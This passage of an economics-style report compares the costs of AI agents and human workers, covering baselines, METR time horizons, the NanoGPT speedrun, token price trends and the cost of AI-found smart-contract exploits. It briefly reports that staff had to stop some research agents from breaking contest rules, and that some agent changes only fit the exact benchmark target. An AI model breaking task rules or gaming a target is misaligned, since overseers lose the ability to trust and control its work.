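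These timings are about right for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer. They may also suit a comparison with an attacker, who usually doesn't know the system. They are wrong for a company whose own staff would do the work, and could overstate the human cost by a factor of five or more. The developers in METR's early 2025 experiment were a much harder baseline to beat, because they were working on their own projects.

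The insider is fast because of the months they spent learning the system, and somebody paid for those months. A company that already employs a maintainer can ignore this expense because it cannot get the money back, but a company deciding whether to keep one has to count it.

### What a baseline should report

Readers can redo calculations like these only if a study describes its human baseline, and many don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI models' understanding of images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, 47 of them with a score. Just one stated how much time the people had, which readers need to work out what the human performance would have cost.

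*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, says a report should state how many people took part in the human baseline, how the researchers recruited them and what qualifications they had, including their specific fields if the report calls them experts. It should also give the humans' results, the conditions under which they worked and any important differences between their test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

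Lin and colleagues do well by this standard. They say how they found their ten professionals, list the certificates and past discoveries of most of them, and disclose that the agents ran for longer than the period they scored. These details let readers correct their hourly comparison. Happe and colleagues also give enough detail for readers to replace the wage they used with another.

A cost comparison needs a few more facts than a comparison of ability. It should include the wage, whether that is a salary or a billing rate, and the country it applies to. It should also include the total hours, counting preparation and failed attempts, and how familiar the people were with the system. The human work has to meet the same standard as the agent's, which can mean paying for the review of both. Readers could then substitute their own prices, which is more useful than any single ratio.

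### When the human could not do it

Sometimes the person in the comparison cannot do the task at all, as with the harder hacking exercises that RAND gave first to people and later to agents.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the test with people, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted exercises that simulated three attacks from beginning to end. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with technical training. On the harder attacks, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

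AI may have saved time for those who succeeded. Novices who completed an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences, too, could be due to chance. The models' safeguards slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half had to retry at least three times.

RAND then gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using two models released in early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each exercise in less than an hour, and the model use cost under $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

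Dividing the human cost by the agent's cost makes little sense here. If one novice in 50 could complete a hard exercise, and each worked on it for eight hours at $15 an hour, the wages would come to $6,000 per success. But nobody would try to break into a computer by hiring 50 novices. If no novice succeeded, the human cost per success would be infinite, and so would the saving from using the agent.

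Using an expert's price would give a finite ratio. At $159 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time would cost $1,272, more than 60 times the agent's bill for the whole set. This is only an illustration, because RAND does not say how long the exercises would take an expert. It would also be the wrong comparison for most novices, who would never have hired an expert and so save nothing. The agent changes what these novices can do, and the $20 matters only because they can afford it.

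The evidence for that change is strong but indirect. Researchers, not novices, operated the agent, so RAND's conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference. A novice might not notice that a program had stopped, or know what to do about it. The people in the first test also used chatbots and older models, while the second test used an agent and newer models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the agent and how much from the newer models.

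The cost of under $20 may also be slightly too low. In at least one case, a model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. RAND also points out that nobody was defending the targets. A real defender might notice and stop the attack, and the attacker would then need more attempts or could fail, however little each attempt cost.

The human price can also be missing for lawful users. Happe and Cito suggest that agents could make security tests affordable for charities and small businesses that have never been able to pay professionals. Such an organisation would have no test without the agent, so its savings can't be calculated from a professional's rate of $100 to $300 an hour. It would instead have to decide whether a test is worth about $23 for an average two-hour run, plus the time of someone who can understand the results and repair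 the flaws.

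## How cost changes with longer tasks and larger budgets

A cost ratio measured on one-hour tasks may not hold for week-long tasks, because agents fail more often on long tasks and each failure wastes more money. The usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR's curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts this horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

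A model's time horizon doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and costs $5 to run on a task of that length, while its successor has a horizon of three hours. If the successor costs $15 to run on a three-hour task, the rate is still $5 for each hour of human work it replaces. If it costs $60, the rate has risen to $20 an hour, and part of the longer horizon came from spending more per hour of work. If the rate kept rising, agents could become more expensive than people before they could do a week's work.

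### Ord's hourly rates

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for such a trend in December 2025. He used a METR chart that shows how the horizons of several models grow as the spending allowed per task increases. He could not simply use the amounts METR spent, because METR wants to know the best a model can do at any price and therefore often keeps spending long after the extra money has stopped helping.

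Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a diagonal line, where a task ten times as long costs ten times as much. Human engineers roughly follow such a line, at $120 an hour or more. An agent's curve rises more steeply than the diagonals at first and then flattens. Ord found the cheapest diagonal that each curve touches and called the point where they touch the model's "sweet spot".

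The models' lowest rates ranged from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Rates were far higher near the limit of what a model could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

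Ord was cautious about the most striking numbers. METR had estimated the prices of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an older and very expensive model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. He also had data on only a few models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that these models were all the best available when they came out, and that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly afterwards.

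### Checking the rates against individual runs

The cost of a task can grow because the task is longer, or because the agent uses more computing for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second brings the agent's cost closer to a person's. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that longer tasks explain most of the recent growth, and a later article on the same blog checked this against METR's records of individual runs.

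That analysis took each model's successful runs on tasks about as long as its horizon, estimated what their tokens cost, and divided by the human cost of the same tasks. For current frontier models the median ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The analysis also recalculated the horizons with a spending limit of 1/32 of the human cost, counting any run over the limit as a failure. These horizons were somewhat shorter but still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as those without a limit.

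The same analysis explains why Ord's rates are so high. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches under a given spending cap, and the cap has to cover the most expensive runs that count towards the result. Suppose an agent does one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $20 each. Its horizon might be two hours, but it needs a $20 cap to reach that, because its successes on eight-hour tasks help raise the fitted curve. Dividing $20 by two hours gives $10 an hour, although the agent costs at most $2.50 an hour on the tasks it completes.

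This objection is correct, and the error is large. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method gives a horizon in that range only with a cap of more than $10. Across the models in the analysis, his method gave hourly rates 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful runs. With the analysis's own price estimates, even those inflated rates were $5 to $59 an hour, below Ord's human rate of $120. The finding that some agents cost more than people therefore depended heavily on the prices Ord had warned about.

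The 3% figure understates the cost per success because it leaves out failed runs. At the 50% horizon, a user pays on average for one failed run for every successful one. If both cost the same, the ratio is 6%. If a failed run costs eight times as much as a successful one, as it did for GPT-5.5 in the security tests described earlier, the ratio is 27%. For GPT-5, if we pessimistically assume that every failed run uses up a $10 cap, each success costs $11.29. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $180 for a 90-minute task, so the agent would still cost about 6% as much.

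When the analysis adds failed runs as a check, the median ratio rises for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, and hardly changes for most other models. There is still no upward trend. But a median is a poor way to detect expensive failures. If half the runs fail and every failure costs more than every success, the median falls between the two groups. Making the worst failures ten times as expensive would raise the cost per success but leave the median about the same.

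The token prices are also approximate, because METR's data give only a total token count for each run and the analysis assumed that half the tokens were input and half output. This could overstate costs, since most agents read far more than they write, and much of that input is billed at the cheaper cached rate. The assumption did give reasonable results for the few tasks where METR had recorded the exact bill. On the main question, the reply is stronger than Ord's argument because it uses the costs of actual runs and covers more models. The evidence fits an agent cost of between 5% and 30% of the human cost, failures included, better than it fits 3% or a cost close to a human's.

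### A simple model of cost and length

These ratios apply to tasks at an agent's horizon. A simple model shows how fast the advantage could disappear on longer tasks. Suppose the agent has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in every hour's worth of work. If it completes tasks of one horizon length h half the time, it completes tasks twice as long a quarter of the time and tasks three times as long an eighth of the time. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is then 2^(−t/h).

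Let an attempt cost c dollars per human hour of the task, so that one attempt costs c·t. Dividing by the chance of success gives the expected cost per success:

AI cost = c·t·2^(t/h)

A person paid w dollars an hour costs w·t. Setting the two equal, t cancels out and leaves 2^(t/h) = w/c, so the costs meet at

t = h·log2(w/c)

The table uses a wage of $100 an hour and an agent that costs $3 per human hour for each attempt, or 3% of the human price. This makes w/c about 33 and its base-2 logarithm about 5.06. With a two-hour horizon, the agent and the person cost the same on a task of about ten hours.

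| Length of task | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $12 | $200 | 6% |
| 4 hours | 25% | $48 | $400 | 12% |
| 8 hours | 6.3% | $384 | $800 | 48% |
| 10 hours | 3.1% | $960 | $1,000 | 96% |
| 12 hours | 1.6% | $2,304 | $1,200 | 192% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | $12,288 | $1,600 | 768% |

An attempt that costs 3% of the human price is worth making if it succeeds more than 3% of the time. The agent's cost advantage therefore lasts well past the horizon and then disappears quickly. As task length increases from eight to 16 hours, the human cost doubles while the agent's cost grows 32-fold.

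Ability matters more than price in this model. Halving the cost of an attempt adds one horizon length, which moves the meeting point from 10 hours to 12, while doubling the horizon moves it to 20. Human checking also adds to the cost. In GDPval, reviewing a draft took 27% as long as doing the task. If every attempt needs a review of that length, an attempt costs 30% of the human price instead of 3%, and the meeting point falls to about 3.5 hours.

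The assumption of a constant risk per hour is hard to test on long tasks. METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and its success rates fall more slowly on very long tasks than they would under constant risk. On one such curve, an agent with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 1/(1 + t/h), which is 80% at a quarter of the horizon and 50% at the horizon. With the same prices and a two-hour horizon, the agent's and the expert's costs would meet at about 65 hours, compared with ten under constant risk. Part of the difference may come from averaging, since a few long tasks that suit the agent can keep the average success rate up.

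*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming such a regular curve. For tasks of between two and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to difficulty for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of length. Lengthening an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cost ratio that barely changes between five-minute and half-hour tasks is weak evidence about the ratio for day-long tasks.

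The horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, though their doubling rate hardly changed. In the example above, that would put the meeting point between 4.4 and 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

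For recent models the range is wider still. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is this wide because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would take to do them. At a cost ratio of 3% per attempt, the estimate of 12 hours puts the meeting point at about 61 hours of human work, and the ends of the interval put it at 27 and 334 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that METR published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these abilities as getting harder to measure.

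### Checkpoints and smaller pieces

Costs rise steeply in the table because the agent starts the whole task again after every failure. A user who can see where a run went wrong doesn't have to do that. If an automatic test stopped each run at its first fatal mistake, the agent would still start over, but it would waste less on each failure. In the same model, the cost of a ten-hour task would fall from $960 to about $270, and the meeting point would move from ten hours to about 15.

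Saving work that has passed a test helps much more. If a ten-hour task is divided into five two-hour pieces, with a free and reliable test after each, the agent needs two attempts per piece on average. At $6 per attempt, each piece costs $12 and the whole task costs $60. If the pieces stay the same length, the total cost rises only in proportion to the length of the task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon could do a hundred hours of work for 6% of the human price.

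Tests are rarely free. Suppose a person has to spend half an hour, worth $50, checking each attempt at a piece.

| How the user divides a ten-hour task | Expected cost with a $50 check of each attempt |
|---|---|
| One piece of ten hours | $2,560 |
| Two pieces of five hours | $735 |
| Four pieces of two and a half hours | $547 |
| Five pieces of two hours | $560 |
| Ten pieces of one hour | $750 |

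Dividing the task still makes the agent cheaper than hiring the person for $1,000, but the saving is now less than half, and checking accounts for most of the agent's total cost. Using very small pieces costs more overall than using medium-sized ones because the person has to check so many of them.

The calculation also assumes that a two-hour piece of a large project is as easy as a separate two-hour task, and that correct pieces add up to a correct whole. A programmer can often test one function before writing the next, but in a financial model or a research project, a wrong assumption in the first hour may pass every test until the end. Somebody also has to divide the task and combine the pieces. Many agents already test their own work as they go, so measured horizons include some of the benefit of checkpoints.

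### The budget at which people become cheaper

Some tasks have no natural end. A researcher who makes a program 1% faster can always try for another 1%, so agents and humans have to be compared on how much progress each dollar buys. An early comparison used METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of problems in machine-learning research. Agents did better than human experts with small budgets, but the humans gained more from extra time and money and overtook the agents with large budgets.

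In July 2026, METR turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress, with the agent ahead at smaller budgets and the human ahead at larger ones. METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

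In an earlier review, METR counted four of those records that were credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. In one case, the agent noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. But none of the teams disclosed how much computing they used, and nobody knows how many attempts failed before the successes, so the cost per success cannot be calculated from these records.

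To estimate the human cost, METR asked two leading contestants about six of their records. The six took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimate covering every record was about 16 hours for each 1%, after a correction. At $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

The true cost could well be higher. The estimate leaves out the time one contestant spent thinking about ideas and discussing them, which was about 500 hours according to the interview notes but several days according to METR's main text. Spread over that person's 18 records, 500 hours would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours an average record took. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed.

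METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 GPUs. Training times vary by chance from run to run, so METR repeated the measurements. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table shows how the horizons of the best two change with the assumed cost of human progress.

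| Model | Confirmed speedup | Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | Horizon at $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

A tenfold range in the assumed cost of human progress changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The $14,400 figure is also more than any run could spend, so it must be extrapolated from the curve.

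The speedups give a more direct comparison. At $2,500 of human labour per 1% speedup, the 1.5% from Opus 4.8 would have cost about $3,750 and the 1% from GPT-5.5 about $2,500. If both runs used their full $10,000, Opus 4.8 cost about 2.7 times as much as people would have, and GPT-5.5 about four times as much. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5, and rejected some of the others because they worked only for this exact target. Counting only the acceptable changes, Opus 4.8 cost more than four times as much as people would have, and GPT-5.5 about eight times as much.

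Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have made these agents look three to ten times cheaper than they were. RE-Bench's comparison of spending left out the computing used in experiments, so it is hard to compare with METR's newer results. The human contestants spent much less on computing. The two whom METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of their records. A single $10,000 agent run spent about as much on experiments as both of them combined.

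METR thinks its set-up wasted computing and that a better one would be much cheaper. It does not expect this to change the expenditure horizon much, because the agents found most of their improvements early and then nearly stopped. If an agent gains 1.5% for $500 and nothing afterwards, and a human needs $3,750 to catch up, the horizon is $3,750 and the agent saves $3,250. If the agent gained the same 1.5% for $50, the horizon would still be $3,750, but the saving would be $3,700. The horizon therefore does not show how large the saving is, and METR suggests measuring the saving separately.

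Running an agent twice won't necessarily give twice the progress, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks quickly until they are bare, and a second agent of the same height finds nothing left. People pick more slowly but can reach higher, so their progress is steadier. An agent's early cost per improvement therefore poorly predicts the cost of the next one.

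These experiments tested agents working alone. A researcher who lets an agent try the easy improvements and then takes over might do better than either would alone, but METR did not measure this. If future agents keep improving at least as steadily as people do, the two curves may never cross, in which case the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this held across frontier research, many definitions would count AI research as automated.

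### Newer models with more computing

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run these models on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. Its results cannot be converted into expenditure horizons, because nobody has estimated what human progress costs in that contest and Prime Intellect did not publish its agents' costs in dollars.

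Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a first trial in which agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks. The Opus agent got training down to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. Together the agents used about 14,000 GPU hours, which at an assumed $3 an hour would cost $42,000, not counting tokens. They borrowed heavily from improvements that people were publishing at the time, and when Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, they made no progress. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to see what an agent was doing, but sometimes to restart it or to stop it breaking the rules.

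Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents tried to reduce the number of steps from 3,290, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. After one day, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps, slightly better than Opus 4.8 managed in three days on the same number of GPUs. Newer models therefore probably have longer expenditure horizons than the models METR measured, though none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

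Even Fable 5 slowed down, removing 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Eight GPUs at $3 an hour each cost $576 a day, so each step removed cost about $2 on the first day and about $16 afterwards, not counting tokens. The average over the whole run, about $9, is not close to the cost in either period. These figures also exclude discarded runs. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

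## Falling token prices and what they predict

A dollar figure for an AI agent goes out of date quickly. Writers often allow for this by assuming that AI gets about ten times cheaper every year, so a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 in a year. Whether that assumption holds depends on which price they mean. The price per token is what a provider lists, and multiplying it by the number of tokens a task uses gives the bill for that task. The price of a fixed score is the lowest bill at which any model reaches a given result on a benchmark. The price of the best available model is the bill for whichever model leads at the time.

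The cost of using the best model and the cost of achieving a given success rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose this year's best model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens on a task and succeeds 60% of the time, so an attempt costs $1. Next year's best model costs $5 per million tokens, uses 300,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, and a small new model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. An attempt with the best model then costs $1.50, even though its price per token has halved, while the cost of an attempt with a 60% success rate has fallen to 10 cents.

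Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years. The most expensive class showed no clear trend, because models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. The number of tokens used per task has also often risen. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Opus 4.6 produced about 58 million tokens on a standard set of tests, twice as many as Opus 4.5. Its price per output token would have had to halve to keep the total cost of output tokens the same.

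*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On the same benchmarks and over the same period, the price of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The rise is less certain than the fall because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

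### One autumn of list prices

OpenAI raised and lowered its prices several times in the autumn of 2026. The table gives dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Month | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before September | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
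| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it needed a third as many tokens for coding, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the cost per coding task was about the same. On the company's general index, which combines many kinds of tests, Astra cost more because the token savings were too small to make up for the higher price.

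Later that month, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, crediting improvements in how it runs models and caches text (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). It also launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredth of Astra's prices. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol at the same input and output prices, but the price of cached input fell from $0.20 to $0.10. The new model wrote 10% to 30% more tokens, yet its cost per task was 31% lower, at $0.72 instead of $1.05 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*). Cheaper cached input could explain the whole saving only if cached input had made up more than 60% of the cost per task. Otherwise, the new model must also have read less text.

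Input and output prices alone don't show changes like this. The invented 40-step run from the first section, in which an agent rereads 1.87 million tokens, would cost $3.97 on GPT-6 Astra. It would cost $2.43 on GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming the same 25% surcharge for storing text. The bill would fall by 39%, although the input and output prices fell by only 20%.

In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the general index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most of the saving comes from Sol's input and output prices, which are a fifth of Astra's and would alone bring the cost down to 20%. Cheaper caching or fewer tokens must account for the rest.

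Astra was 11 weeks old at that point. If costs kept falling at that rate, they would drop about 10,000-fold in a year, which nobody expects. Part of the fall is due to Astra's high initial cost. On the index version used at Astra's launch, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score of 61 and cost less, so Astra was never the cheapest way to reach that score. On a later version, Astra was six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost $1.67 per task on the older version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, and $3.26 on the newer one, although its token price had not changed. A trend in cost per task therefore means little if the tasks change between measurements.

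### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

The best-known recent estimate is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI arrived at this figure. Epoch took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, found the lowest cost of reaching each score at different dates over three years, and measured how fast that cost fell. The average fall was 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. Costs fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold per year, and slower in games, at 7- to 10-fold.

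Their main example is doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could get 75% of them right for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. This is much faster than the average fall of 13-fold a year, which would have cut the price only about 47-fold in 18 months, to 0.6 cents.

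The decline in the example is steep partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices initially fall by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year, and two years later by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Cost projections for an ability that has been on sale for two years should therefore use a rate much lower than 13-fold a year.

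Earlier estimates varied more widely. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on doctorate-level science questions. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch doubted that they would last. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. They priced the whole benchmark run instead of a single token, so they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data start in April 2024, after the first rush of price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch, they found that prices fell faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

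Programming is closer than science questions to most of the work in this comparison, but the evidence is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues estimate from 13 data points that prices fall 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%. They had no record of past prices for cached text, which is a large part of the bill in agent work, so they used current ones. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* fitted a trend to results on a different programming benchmark, but had so few data that its estimate depends more on the statistical method than on the data. Three methods gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or yearly falls of about 31-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold.

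In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price per token rose slightly, but because the models on sale became more capable, the price at constant ability fell by about 40% a year (confidence interval 10% to 59%). Half of that fall came in two months when new models arrived, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

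Zhu's 40% fall, which is less than twofold, is compatible with Epoch's 13-fold fall because they measure different prices. Zhu averages the price per token over everything on sale, while Epoch tracks the price per answer of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The price per answer also falls when a model needs fewer tokens for each answer. Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but had token counts from only one date and could not tell whether that price had risen or fallen.

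Both could be right for different buyers. Someone who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months may see costs fall at roughly Epoch's rate. Someone who stays with one model saves little, because in Zhu's data the price of an existing model fell by only about 7% a year. A buyer who always wants the best model may see the bill rise.

Zhu also reports that six of the nine benchmarks in one test showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimated price fall was 29% a year, with an interval that included zero. If a small new model has partly memorised a benchmark, it matches an older model's score without matching its ability, so the price of a fixed score falls faster than the price of equally good work. This matters especially for agents, whose targets are rarely in any training set.

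### Shorter runs and 3.4 times as many exploits

Forecasts about attacks often rely on tokens per task instead of prices. In their study of smart contracts, Xiao and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models, released over about six months, and found that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. The same computing budget would therefore pay for about 3.4 times as many exploits (1/0.298).

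The arithmetic is right if the price per token stays the same, but the 70.2% is less certain than it looks. A figure caption in the same study gives 65.8%, which would mean 2.9 times as many exploits. The caption also gives an average fall of 22% per generation, apparently 65.8% divided by the three steps between four models. Three falls of 22% compound to only 53%, and a total of 65.8% requires about 30% per step. The study's forecast of a further 22% fall every two months may therefore be too low. The study also estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four, and these counts don't distinguish cheap cached text from expensive output.

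A larger problem is that the measurement covers only successful runs on contracts that attackers had already exploited. In the scan of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, which produced the cost of $1,738 per find, only two runs succeeded. If those two runs cost the average $1.22 each, making them 70.2% cheaper would save less than $2 of the scan's $3,476 total and reduce the cost per find to $1,737. The cost per find would fall to about $518 only if the unsuccessful runs also became 70.2% cheaper. A model that reads code more efficiently could plausibly achieve this, but a more persistent model might spend longer on each contract before stopping. The study has no data on unsuccessful runs to show whether their cost would rise or fall.

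### What list prices leave out

A provider's list price can differ from what a customer pays and from what the computing costs. Large customers get confidential discounts, so the prices they pay may have fallen faster or more slowly than list prices, depending on whether the discounts have grown or shrunk. Zhu says that public records can't show which.

Many people pay a flat monthly fee instead. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) quotes the writer Ethan Ding on companies that charged $20 a month, roughly what the service cost them, and gave up profit to grow. Under such a plan, someone who uses $200 worth of tokens at list price pays a tenth of that price, while someone who uses $5 worth pays four times the list price. The heavy user pays nothing extra for another task until they reach the provider's usage limit. A cost per attempt calculated from list prices therefore overstates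 what the heavy user pays, but they can't make a thousand times as many attempts on the same plan.

Providers may also be selling below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so part of the fall in prices could be a subsidy. Losses don't prove this, because a company can make money on every token and still lose more on training its next model. Prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are better evidence. Many companies compete to host them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics for the best-value open-weight models, compared with 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold for all best-value models. Most of the fall in science therefore seems to reflect lower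 computing costs, while more than half of the factor in mathematics may come from shrinking profit margins. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

The end of a subsidy would raise prices only once. If providers now charge half of what the computing costs them, they would have to double their prices to break even. If technical progress cuts prices 4.6-fold a year, it would cancel out that increase in five and a half months.

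Shortages are harder to see in a price list. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, even though the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. When computing is scarce, a provider can raise its prices or keep them and limit how much each customer uses. If it limits use, the list price is still correct for one run, but a customer who needs 10,000 runs this week may not be able to buy them all.

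A user who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't pay a provider's token prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Suppose such a card costs $3,000, lasts three years and uses 8 cents of electricity per hour of use. An hour of use then costs about 19 cents if the card runs all the time, and about $1.22 if it runs a tenth of the time, because the purchase price is spread over fewer hours. No provider can later raise this cost, withdraw the model or limit its use.

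### From $1,738 to $134

Dividing $1,738 by 13 gives about $134 as the cost of finding a usable flaw in a smart contract one year after the scan of October 2025, and about $10 after two years. Other published rates give very different answers:

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, token prices at constant ability | $1,040 | $630 |
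| 4.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, software repair | $370 | $80 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, mathematics, science and games | $134 | $10 |
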